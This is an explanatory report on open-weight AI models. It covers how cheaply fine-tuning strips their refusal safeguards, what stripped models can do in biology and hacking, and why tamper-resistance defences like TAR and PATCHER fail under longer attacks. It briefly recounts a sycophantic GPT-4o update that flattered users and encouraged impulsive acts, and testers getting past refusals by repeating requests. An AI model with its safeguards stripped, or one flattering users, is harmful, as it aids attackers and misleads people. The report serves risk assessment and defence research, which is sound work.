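# Dividing AI safety effort when users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards

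## Open weights, removable safeguards and the four places to intervene

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run, change and share. People can use a closed model only through a service that its developer or a licensed host controls. DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen models are open-weight. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, and OpenAI has released models of both kinds.

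Most leading developers train their models to decline harmful requests. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can undo that training cheaply and permanently, and share the altered version. Developers, hosting companies and governments therefore have to work out where safety effort is still useful once users can remove the developer's safeguards.

### What the weights hold

A language model is a network of simple calculating units, and a weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection between them. Training adjusts the weights each time the model makes a mistake, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. The trained model is stored as a file of numbers. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, the file holds 116.8 billion parameters and takes up 60.8 gibibytes, so the model can run on one data-centre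 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Training it took 2.1 million chip-hours, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), but copying it takes one large download.

Developers make such a model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model acquires most of its knowledge from trillions of fragments of text. In post-training, developers shape its behavior by showing it examples of good answers, then having it write its own and rewarding the better ones. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is part of post-training.

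A model that declines to explain how to break into a server may still know a good deal about servers. Some researchers go further and hold that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, while later training only selects a style of answer. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps rising through long post-training, which would be odd if only style changed. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) traces part of this dispute to undefined terms such as "knowledge". The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) supports the narrower claim that, in selected models, refusals change more readily than knowledge and reasoning do, though this does not mean that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end. The narrower claim is enough to create a problem, because a stripped model, meaning an open-weight model whose refusals someone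 has removed, can keep most of its usefulness.

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

Besides training closed models to refuse harmful requests, developers screen inputs and outputs, watch for patterns of abuse and close the accounts of people who break the rules. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain why none of these other protections carries over reliably to open-weight models. A developer can ship a filter alongside the weights, but the person running the model can leave it off. Access rules also lose their force because the weights are public.

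Users can also change the model itself. Tampering is any change to a model's weights or internal activity that weakens its safeguards. One form is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of chosen data. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most hope to make the work laborious. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change.

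Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show why it matters whether a developer can recall a model. On Friday 25 April, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the closed model that ChatGPT then used. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night staff changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The rollback applied to every ChatGPT user, including those who had noticed nothing wrong.

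Casper and colleagues put downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at more than 3 million a month from Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. If a fault turned up in the model, OpenAI could only publish a corrected version and urge people to switch. The company acknowledged in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the model to get past its refusals, and that OpenAI would have no way to add protections or revoke access.

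Although releasing a model's weights is irreversible, a repository can still delist the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts delisting as a significant barrier to casual misusers, though not to a motivated person who finds a copy elsewhere. Closed models are not secure either. People get past their refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and customers have overridden safeguards through fine-tuning services that some companies sell. But the developer of a closed model can still find out and respond. Once the weights are public, nobody can see most of the use, and a fix reaches only those who choose to install it.

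### What open weights are good for

The case for publishing model weights is strong, and people who worry about misuse make it too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists several practical benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. An organisation can run an open-weight model privately, without sending data back to the provider. It can adapt the model to its own work and pay only for computing. No supplier can alter or retire the model. A clinic with confidential records has reason to care about all of these benefits, as does a developer working in a language that the large companies neglect.

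Open weights directly benefit safety research. Some studies of how a model arrives at its answers need the weights, which a paid service does not expose. DeepSeek's release of R1 let outside researchers examine a model close to the best then available, and AISI's transparency team relies on open weights for part of its work. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims, but they usually cannot rebuild the model because most developers keep back the training data and code. For this reason, "open-weight" is a more accurate term than "open source".

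Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so without published weights a few firms would control access to the technology for most countries and nearly all universities. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists competition and wider participation among the main benefits of open weights. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models and so has a stake in the case for them. But AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* also credits open models with reducing market concentration.

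The benefit to security is harder to judge. Tse and colleagues note that defenders can inspect open models and run them on their own machines to find flaws and respond to attacks. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, doubts that this settles the question, because defenders have to guard every way in when an attacker needs only one, and they hesitate to put unreliable AI tools into critical systems. The economic gains are also uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight AI and had to reason from older work on open-source software.

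Whether the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the added risk depends on how capable the model is. They may well do so for a model too weak to be dangerous. The judgment is harder for the most capable open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by months.

### Following one request from model to damage

Suppose a man asks an AI model to write a program that locks a hospital's computer files so that he can demand a ransom. Someone might have arranged to stop him at any of four places.

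The nearest place to intervene is the model itself. Refusal training may lead it to decline harmful requests. It may also be of little help because its developer used data filtering, which removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Such protections go wherever the weights go.

If the man has found a stripped model that will comply, he still has to run it somewhere. Many people use an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines and sells access. If he does, the provider's classifier (a smaller model that sorts requests into acceptable and suspect) can flag his request, and its staff can ban his account. These are deployment controls, and they can overlap. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google's cloud service applies its own check for child abuse images to the Anthropic models it hosts, on top of Anthropic's filters. None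 of these controls apply to a model on a private machine with no link to a commercial service.

So the man decides to run the model at home. He needs a copy of the weights and a computer that can handle them, and both come through chokepoints, which are steps that many users must pass through and few actors control. Hugging Face is the obvious example. People who run models locally rely so heavily on its catalogue, file formats and loading tools that *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes it as nearing an "obligatory passage point". If Hugging Face takes down the version without safeguards, he will find it harder to get a copy. For the largest models, he must also buy or rent many advanced chips.

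If the attacker manages it and the program works, the last layer is the hospital's own readiness. A second login step may stop him from getting in with the stolen password. If he gets in anyway, a divided network can confine the damage to one department, and offline backups let staff restore the files without paying. These defenses are examples of societal resilience, which is society's ability to avoid, withstand and recover from harmful uses of AI that is already available. They work the same whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or no AI at all.

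The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts protections a little differently, into training, deployment, monitoring after deployment and resilience. For open weights, it makes more sense to combine deployment and monitoring into one layer, since both depend on a host, and to treat the supply of model copies and chips as a separate layer.

Experts often picture such layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where whatever slips through a hole in one slice meets the next. If two layers each let through one attempt in ten and fail independently, only one attempt in a hundred gets past both. With open weights, the refusals and the deployment controls don't fail independently, because the man in the example escapes both by downloading a model stripped of its safeguards and running it at home.

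### Coverage, durability and growing capability

Coverage, one of three measures for comparing the layers, is the share of harmful attempts that a layer has any chance of stopping. It is easy to confuse with how well the layer works on the attempts it meets. In a hypothetical case where 40 of every 100 harmful attempts go through a hosting company and its classifiers catch 99% of those, the classifiers stop about 40 attempts. A cruder control that meets all 100 and stops half of them does more good, even though it fails on 50% of the attempts it meets and the classifiers fail on only 1%.

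A layer's durability is how long it keeps working as people try to defeat it and models improve. Refusal training on an open-weight model may last only until someone posts a copy with the refusals removed. A hospital's offline backups keep working as long as staff maintain them, though they don't help if patient records are stolen.

The last measure is whether a layer matters more or less as models become more capable, and whether it becomes easier to get around. The answer may differ between layers. *Beyond Training* argues that as open-weight models approach the frontier, controls on commercial platforms cover a shrinking share of AI use. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a safeguarded model and its stripped version widens with size, so refusals hold back more in a larger model and removing them releases more. The chip layer may instead become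 harder to get around, because the largest models are also the hardest to run.

All of this matters only to the extent that a model provides uplift, meaning how much it adds to a person's ability to cause harm beyond other available means. Blocking requests for something any search engine would supply achieves very little, however good the coverage is.

### Three actors behind the word "user"

At least three kinds of actors are involved with open weights, and the layers affect each differently. Much writing on the subject groups them together as "users".

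The hobbyist, with one machine and no staff, can run a small model, since gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. A laptop costing about $400 can now remove the safeguards as well, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The hobbyist cannot serve or retrain the largest open-weight models.

The funded group might be a government programme or a criminal business that employs engineers. It can rent or own many chips, retrain a large model and wait months for a result. Such groups vary considerably, and Zhang proposes describing them by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Test results mean little without such a description. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction,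 but we can infer almost nothing from this about how much the model would help a lone amateur.

Tse and colleagues stress that people with few resources need not make any difficult changes, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and release the result for everyone to download. A safeguard that only experts can remove therefore protects against amateurs only until one expert publishes a version without it.

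The inference provider may have no harmful purpose. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of these services, includes large cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, chip makers such as Cerebras and Groq, and decentralised networks such as Akash. A provider that hosts an open-weight model holds the weights, as the hobbyist does, but it can also screen requests and ban customers, as the developer of a closed model does. The provider largely decides for itself whether to do so, and a hobbyist whose laptop cannot run a large model with its safeguards removed needs only one provider willing to serve it.

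## How cheaply refusals are removed and what the stripped models can do

Refusals are easy to remove because they are a shallow behavior added on top of abilities the model had already learned. Removing them only requires changing how the model responds to requests, which takes far less training than teaching it the knowledge did.

If this account is right, removing refusals should be cheap, and a stripped model should know about as much as the original. Test results mostly support both predictions. It is harder to say how much harm a stripped model would help someone cause.

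### What removal costs

In a 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, an expert spent about 10 hours and less than $500 worth of computing stripping the model's safeguards. Afterward, the model refused 5% of harmful test requests, down from 100%, and kept nearly all its abilities. Clark (2026) quotes the result in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 454* and describes K2.5 as probably the best large open-weight model of the time.

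The $500 leaves out the expert's skill, which most people don't have, though they can download a version that someone else has stripped.

### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

A single success might reflect one badly protected model, so *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. It used nine kinds of tampering, most of them deliberate attacks. The rest imitated a well-meaning user who trains a model on harmless material. An attack can fail because of poor settings, so the team tried 40 configurations for each pairing of model and attack and reported the most harmful result.

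They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. A high score meant that the model had complied and that its answer was specific and convincing. They counted a tampered version only if its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning had dropped by no more than 10%, so a model that scored 50% before tampering had to score at least 45% afterward.

The limit matters because it is easy to produce a model that complies with every request but can do little well. When the team sought the highest harmfulness score regardless of lost ability, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's general test score from 59% to 18%.

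Even with the limit in place, every model's worst harmfulness score exceeded 0.74. The models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added defenses reached 0.86 to 0.90. Five of the 21 models had added defenses, some built specifically to resist tampering, but these defenses mostly failed against deliberate attacks. Training on harmless material also raised harmfulness scores, with little loss of ability.

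These scores measure how harmful a model can become, but tampering accounts for only part of them. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model barely refused requests to begin with and scored 0.64 before anyone had altered it, so the worst attack added only 0.26.

### Larger models have more to release

The models in the main TamperBench comparison are small enough for a hobbyist to run. Results for larger models matter more because those models contain more knowledge. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) covers Llama and Qwen models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Its four authors work at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation that also took part in TamperBench, so the two studies are not fully independent.

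The team tested each model's knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects relevant to weapons, which models rarely refuse because the questions themselves are harmless. They tested its willingness to help by making openly dangerous requests and counting how often it complied. They multiplied the rate of correct answers by the rate of compliance to estimate what they call effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the difference in this figure between the original model and the stripped one.

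The smallest Llama model answered about 55% of the biology questions correctly, and the largest about 85%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed those scores, but it raised compliance from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%.

A worked example shows why the gap grows with model size. Suppose removal raises compliance from 5% to 95% in two models, a smaller one that answers 55% of the knowledge questions correctly and a larger one that answers 85%. The smaller model's score, which is compliance multiplied by accuracy, rises from about 0.03 to 0.52, and the larger model's rises from about 0.04 to 0.81. The two models look almost equally safe while their refusals are intact, so a developer who tests only the intact model will miss most of the added danger that comes with size.

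The measure is rough. Each knowledge question has four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing but complied with every request would score about 0.25 for dangerous capability by guessing. Dombrowski and colleagues also point out that a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones, in which case their figures overstate the risk. The finding that the gap widens with model size is more reliable than any single score, though it is based on only two model families.

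There is less evidence on whether very large models are harder to strip. In preliminary tests, Hossain and colleagues applied one attack to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 70 billion. The models' harmfulness scores were 0.86 and 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter versions. After a different attack, the larger Qwen model scored 0.88, almost the same as the smaller one. The larger models were no harder to strip in these tests, but the biggest open-weight models are many times their size.

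Above that size, the obstacle seems to be equipment. Dombrowski and colleagues could not run their standard software on the 405-billion-parameter Llama model with the eight data-centre chips they had, so they wrote a separate program to remove the safeguards from a compressed copy. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because altering and running such models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. The Kimi K2.5 result suggests that, for a skilled person, altering such a model may cost less than running it.

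### What a stripped model loses

Removing refusals can also make a model worse at ordinary work. Dombrowski and colleagues had another AI model rate models' answers to 100 harmless trivia questions before and after removal. One class of methods typically lowered the ratings by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Another class left the answers' quality almost unchanged. An attacker can choose a method from the second class, so the risk of damaging the model is not a reliable deterrent.

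The multiple-choice scores had not clearly shown this damage. TamperBench's results therefore call for some caution, because the benchmark uses a single test of knowledge and reasoning to limit how much ability a model can lose. Some of the versions that passed may write worse answers than their test scores suggest.

### Compliance and uplift

A model that complies with a dangerous request does not necessarily help the user cause harm. Its answer may be wrong or easy to find with a search engine. Even if the answer is correct and hard to find elsewhere, the user may lack the materials or practical skill to use it. Compliance is easy to count, but the risk depends on uplift, which is how much more harm the user can do with the model than without it.

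Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists exploiting technology, tried to measure both in a pilot study in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Each test was a single written question, with no follow-up or second attempt. The testers made the same requests with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and as a researcher.

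Compliance was 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research, although the technical content of the requests was the same. The pilot also included two stripped models that outsiders had made and posted publicly, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

The 42% figure is the fairer one to compare with the stripped models, because a person planning an attack has good reason to lie about their purpose. On that comparison, removing the refusals roughly doubles compliance, which is a serious increase but much smaller than the jump from under 5% to 95% in the safety-gap study. Anyone with a plausible story can already get part of what stripping provides. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked as the safest, so closed models were not consistently safer than open ones.

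To estimate uplift, the testers ran equivalent web searches automatically and graded how far each model's answer went beyond the results. Around a third of responses gave real assistance beyond the search results. This comparison is a better measure than compliance alone, but it only compares texts. Nobody in the pilot tried to carry out a plan with and without a model's help, so the study cannot show how many more people would succeed with that help.

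The test was also a first run, covering 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, and two stripped models are too few to represent all the others. The single-question format probably makes the intact models look safer than they are, since a real user can rephrase a request or keep asking.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can run a more demanding test by attacking the model and measuring what the modified version can do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the assumed attacker as a skilled team with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, able to retrain gpt-oss extensively but not to build an equally good model from scratch.

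The researchers cut the model's refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. This training goes well beyond removing refusals, because the researchers were also looking for abilities that the released model does not yet show.

The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, so this comparison indicates how dangerous the altered model is in absolute terms. They also compared it with the leading open-weight models of the time, including DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. That comparison indicates its marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that of models people can already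 obtain.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored lower than o3 on the rest. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than R1. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the team had trained it specifically on that task.

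The hacking version barely improved. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches. On simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attack without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI then released gpt-oss. The company was judging its own product, but the comparison was biased against the case for release. gpt-oss received the extra training and its open-weight rivals did not, so the study probably overstated how far ahead of them it was. A real attacker might also do better than the study did, because Wallace and colleagues used fairly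 small sets of training material and simple tools, and did not try to restore the hazardous biology data that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

Tse and colleagues consider this kind of test necessary before any frontier open-weight release. They also want developers to estimate the safety gap before training, while the model's size can still change. Such testing was rare in 2025, when Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for dangerous capabilities with the safeguards removed.

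### Whether the result still applies in late 2026

OpenAI's conclusion applied to one model and its competitors in mid-2025. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High level.

Open models have clearly improved at hacking. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the planned release of its weights. The test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed the attack in one of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks a month earlier, reached step 11 on average.

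K3's success cannot be compared directly with gpt-oss's zero because OpenAI used different simulated networks. The exercise was also easier than a real attack, since the testers gave the model initial access to a network that had a deliberately built route through it and no defenders. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so in about 20 cases. Even so, an open-weight model can now sometimes carry out a long attack on a small, weakly defended network by itself.

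Refusals played almost no part in these results. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive work. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused when AISI tested it, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. Removing a model's safeguards adds little risk in this field because they block so little to begin with, and the risk depends almost entirely on how capable the model is.

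The evidence on biology is less direct. Clark reports that the researchers who evaluated Kimi K2.5 judged its abilities in fields with both peaceful and harmful uses to be similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Those two models are newer than o3, which the altered gpt-oss failed to beat. o3 is therefore no longer a useful indication of what open models can do, though this does not prove that K2.5 would help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI's reassurance about gpt-oss may still be right for that model, but it is very weak evidence about K2.5 or K3.

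If developers compare each release only with existing open models, every release can look acceptable because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such small increases can add up to a large one. A developer could truthfully report in late 2026 that its new model adds little to the risk from K3, even if K3 had never gone through a test like OpenAI's. Wallace and colleagues recommend judging absolute risk as well, so that open models don't pass a dangerous level unnoticed through a series of small increases.

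## Training a model to resist later tampering

Ordinary refusal training is easy to undo partly because nobody designed it to survive further training. Since 2022, researchers have been trying to build safeguards that can survive it. They aim to increase tamper resistance, the effort it takes to undo a safeguard while keeping the model useful.

An attacker needs a tampered model to comply with harmful requests and still be capable enough to be useful. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 defences and grouped them by which of these two outcomes each is meant to prevent. Twelve use anchoring, which aims to keep the model refusing however the attacker trains it. Three use self-destruction, which lets the attacker make the model comply but aims to ruin its general ability in the process.

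### Four training objectives

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far a model's answers are from the desired ones. To make a model resist tampering, a developer adds a term to the loss. Zloczower and colleagues found that the 15 defences use only four kinds of added term.

In the formulas, $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights. Every defence starts from an ordinary alignment loss:

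$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) = L_s(\theta) + L_c(\theta)$$

The safety loss $L_s$ is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and the capability loss $L_c$ is low when it does ordinary tasks well. Without $L_c$, training could produce a model that is safe but useless. The harmful loss $L_h$ is low when the model gives the answers an attacker wants. $D_h$ is a set of harmful examples and $D_c$ a set of ordinary ones. The developer chooses $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to set how much each term counts.

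One objective is stability within a bounded region:

$$L_1(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta)$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the model's weights or internal activity, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the developer prepares for, such as all those below a certain size. The "max" picks out the change in $\Delta$ that damages alignment most, so lowering this loss produces a model that stays safe and useful even after that change. A defence called Vaccine applies such changes to the model's internal activity during safety training. Another, VAA, applies them to the weights and puts extra emphasis on the safety examples on which the model is doing worst. Neither protects against changes outside $\Delta$, which an attacker can produce by continuing to train the model.

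A developer can instead try to remove harmful information from a finished model:

$$L_2(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta; D_h)$$

Because of the minus sign, training now pushes the harmful loss up. The penalty $R_{\text{purge}}$ stays high while the model's internal activity on harmful examples contains structure that an attacker could use. The RepNoise defence lowers this penalty by making that activity resemble random noise. But the developer can only scramble what is in the model at the time, and later training may rebuild it. Data filtering instead keeps the information out of the model from the start.

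The next objective trains the model against a simulated attack:

$$L_3(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; D_h)$$

During training, the developer simulates an attack on the model, which produces the weights $\theta'$. The term $R$ penalises unwanted behaviour at those weights. Anchoring defences, such as TAR, penalise compliance with harmful requests. In self-destruction defences, the penalty is for still working well. CTRAP, for example, trains the attacked model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error message. Both defences prepare the model only for attacks like the simulated one, which may be a single step long.

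The last objective couples harm to loss of ability:

$$L_4(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta; D_h, D_c)$$

$L_{\text{couple}}$ is low when any change that improves the model's harmful answers also worsens its ordinary ones. A defence called SEAM directly trains the model so that improving one worsens the other. SDD uses a simpler method. It trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text, in the hope that undoing this habit will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions. The link between harmful and ordinary answers is learned, so further training can weaken it.

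The categories overlap somewhat. One defence combines two objectives, and Zloczower and colleagues place another, AntiDote, under the bounded region in their tables but under simulated attacks in their text. Their main criticism of all four objectives is that the developer builds the protection around limited assumptions about the attacker, and that nothing enforces it once the weights are public.

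### How later tests changed the early claims

The idea goes back to *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022). Henderson and colleagues wanted to increase the data and computing an attacker would need until starting from scratch was the better option. Zloczower and colleagues class the method as anchoring, despite the paper's title, because it tries to stop the model from learning the harmful task at all. In a small experiment, Henderson and colleagues largely prevented a language model from learning to identify people's gender, while it could still learn to identify their professions.

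Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They tested it against up to 26 attacks and reported that it could withstand hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Earlier safeguards had failed after a handful of steps.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested two of these training methods, TAR and RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that repeating an attack with different random seeds, or changing details such as the training data, overturned the original conclusions that the methods resist tampering.

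In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an attacker could restore dangerous biology knowledge that earlier training had suppressed. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. At the lowest of five rates, the model trained with TAR never passed the target score of 60% during the test. At the other four, it passed that score after an average of 66 to 126 steps. A Llama model without this defence took 10 to 30 steps at the same rates.

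By this measure, TAR makes the attack take roughly three to seven times longer. Some of the difference arises because the TAR model started with a score of 29% and the ordinary model with 48%. RepNoise took only 30 to 40 steps at those four rates.

One later comparison, in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), found that TAR did worse than ordinary safety training. After an attack, a TAR model complied with 91% of requests on one harmful test, compared with 56% for a model that had only ordinary safety training. The paper introduces a rival defence and used a small model for the comparison, so its version of TAR may not have been the best possible. But there is also good evidence from other work that defences like TAR offer limited protection. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences resist thousands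 of harmful training examples, while outside testers find that the best methods resist several hundred training steps. Hossain and colleagues also found that added defences mostly failed against deliberate attacks.

### What happened when the attack simply continued

Unlike Qi and colleagues, Zloczower and colleagues kept the details of the attack fixed and let it run longer. They built six of the 15 defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) separately into four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. They then trained each defended model on harmful examples alone, going through the same set three times at each of three learning rates. This gave 72 defended runs, plus 12 runs on the original models for comparison.

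At 21 points in each run, the researchers gave the model 1,000 harmful requests. Another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how useful they were for the harmful purpose. The researchers also tracked the model's general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end of training than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, it rose during the first pass through the data, as it did in the undefended model.

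The count of 72 out of 72 is limited evidence, because it treats a rise of 0.022 the same as a rise of 0.520 and the team ran each combination only once. The comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence. After three passes on Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model scored 0.528, so the defences had made almost no difference.

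The attack did not always reduce the model's general ability either. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness score of Llama 2 with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its score on the general questions rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

The clearest exception is VAA on Zephyr, where harmfulness never went above 0.069 at any learning rate. But even before any attack, the defended model scored 0.425 on the general questions, compared with 0.664 for the original Zephyr. Few developers would accept such a loss for ordinary users. VAA also resisted attacks less well on the other models.

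In other runs, the attacker made the model harmful but also damaged it. VAA on Qwen3 reached a harmfulness score of 0.363 at the highest learning rate and then fell back to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly the level of guessing, which would leave an attacker little use for the model. CTRAP on Zephyr lost much less general ability, falling from 0.574 to 0.501 as harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521. CTRAP's designers built it to self-destruct, while VAA is meant to anchor, so a defence's intended strategy is evidently a poor guide to how it will fail.

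None of the six defences works mainly by removing harmful information, so the experiment did not test that objective. VAA might also have failed on Zephyr in a longer attack. The team used their general-ability questions to choose the settings for most of the defences, so scores on those questions are not an independent check. The attack was simple, and a real attacker could also change the data or tailor the method to the defence, so these results probably understate what a skilled person could do.

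### The attacker chooses the budget second

Zloczower and colleagues attribute the result to the order in which the two sides act. The developer must choose a defence before release and cannot change it in copies people have already downloaded. The attacker can then study the released weights and decide how long to train. If a defence holds for 1,000 training steps, the attacker can train for 2,000. If the developer had prepared for 2,000, the attacker could have trained for longer still.

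The argument holds, but only on the assumption that a large enough budget defeats the protection. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) distinguishes strong resistance from weak resistance. With strong resistance, the model's harmfulness stays below an acceptable limit however many fine-tuning steps the attacker takes. With weak resistance, it stays below the limit only for a certain number of steps, and the developer hopes that the attacker's budget does not cover more. The argument from the order of moves shows that an attacker with a large enough budget can defeat weak resistance, but not that strong resistance is impossible. An experiment on six defences does not show that either.

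Rosati and colleagues come closer to an impossibility result, proving that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of defences that work by slowing down training. The work required grows only in proportion to the size of the model. The result covers their own defence, which stopped ordinary attacks in their tests when its strength was set high enough. They also found that the work needed to undo it grows with the logarithm of its strength, so each tenfold increase in strength adds only about the same amount of work. The proof does not cover defences that work in other ways, and they urge researchers to look for them.

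Perfect resistance is also impossible for a simpler reason. An attacker with enough money can ignore the released weights and train a new model, so no safeguard can raise the attacker's cost above that of training from scratch. Henderson and colleagues had this limit in mind when they set out to make training from scratch the better option. The practical question is therefore how close to that limit a developer can raise the cost of tampering.

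Present defences come nowhere near making safeguards as expensive to remove as a leading model is to train. Training such a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while the team that removed Kimi K2.5's safeguards spent less than $500 on computing. TAR multiplied the cost of an attack by seven at most in the test by Rosati and colleagues, and the same increase here would bring the total to only a few thousand dollars. The comparison is rough, since the TAR figure comes from a much smaller model and a different kind of attack, but the gap is so wide that these differences hardly matter.

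PATCHER, a defence from 2026, shows how much harder developers can currently make it to remove a model's safeguards. The method, introduced in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, trains a model against much longer simulated attacks than earlier methods did. To save computing, it records how one attack changed the weights and reuses that record for many rounds of defensive training. In the comparison where compliance was 91% with TAR, it was 18% with PATCHER.

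Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps helped a great deal, but further increases helped less. PATCHER became less effective as the attacker used more training examples, and it did much worse when the harmful examples came from an unfamiliar source. With one such source, compliance on the same test was 71%, compared with 76% for ordinary safety training. Training with the basic version of PATCHER also took more than twice as long as ordinary safety training.

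*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer anchoring defence called BECON alongside TAR and RepNoise. BECON makes the harmful loss nearly flat around the released weights, so each early step of an attack achieves little. The table shows the percentage of Llama 2's answers to harmful requests that a moderation model flagged as harmful after attacks of different lengths.

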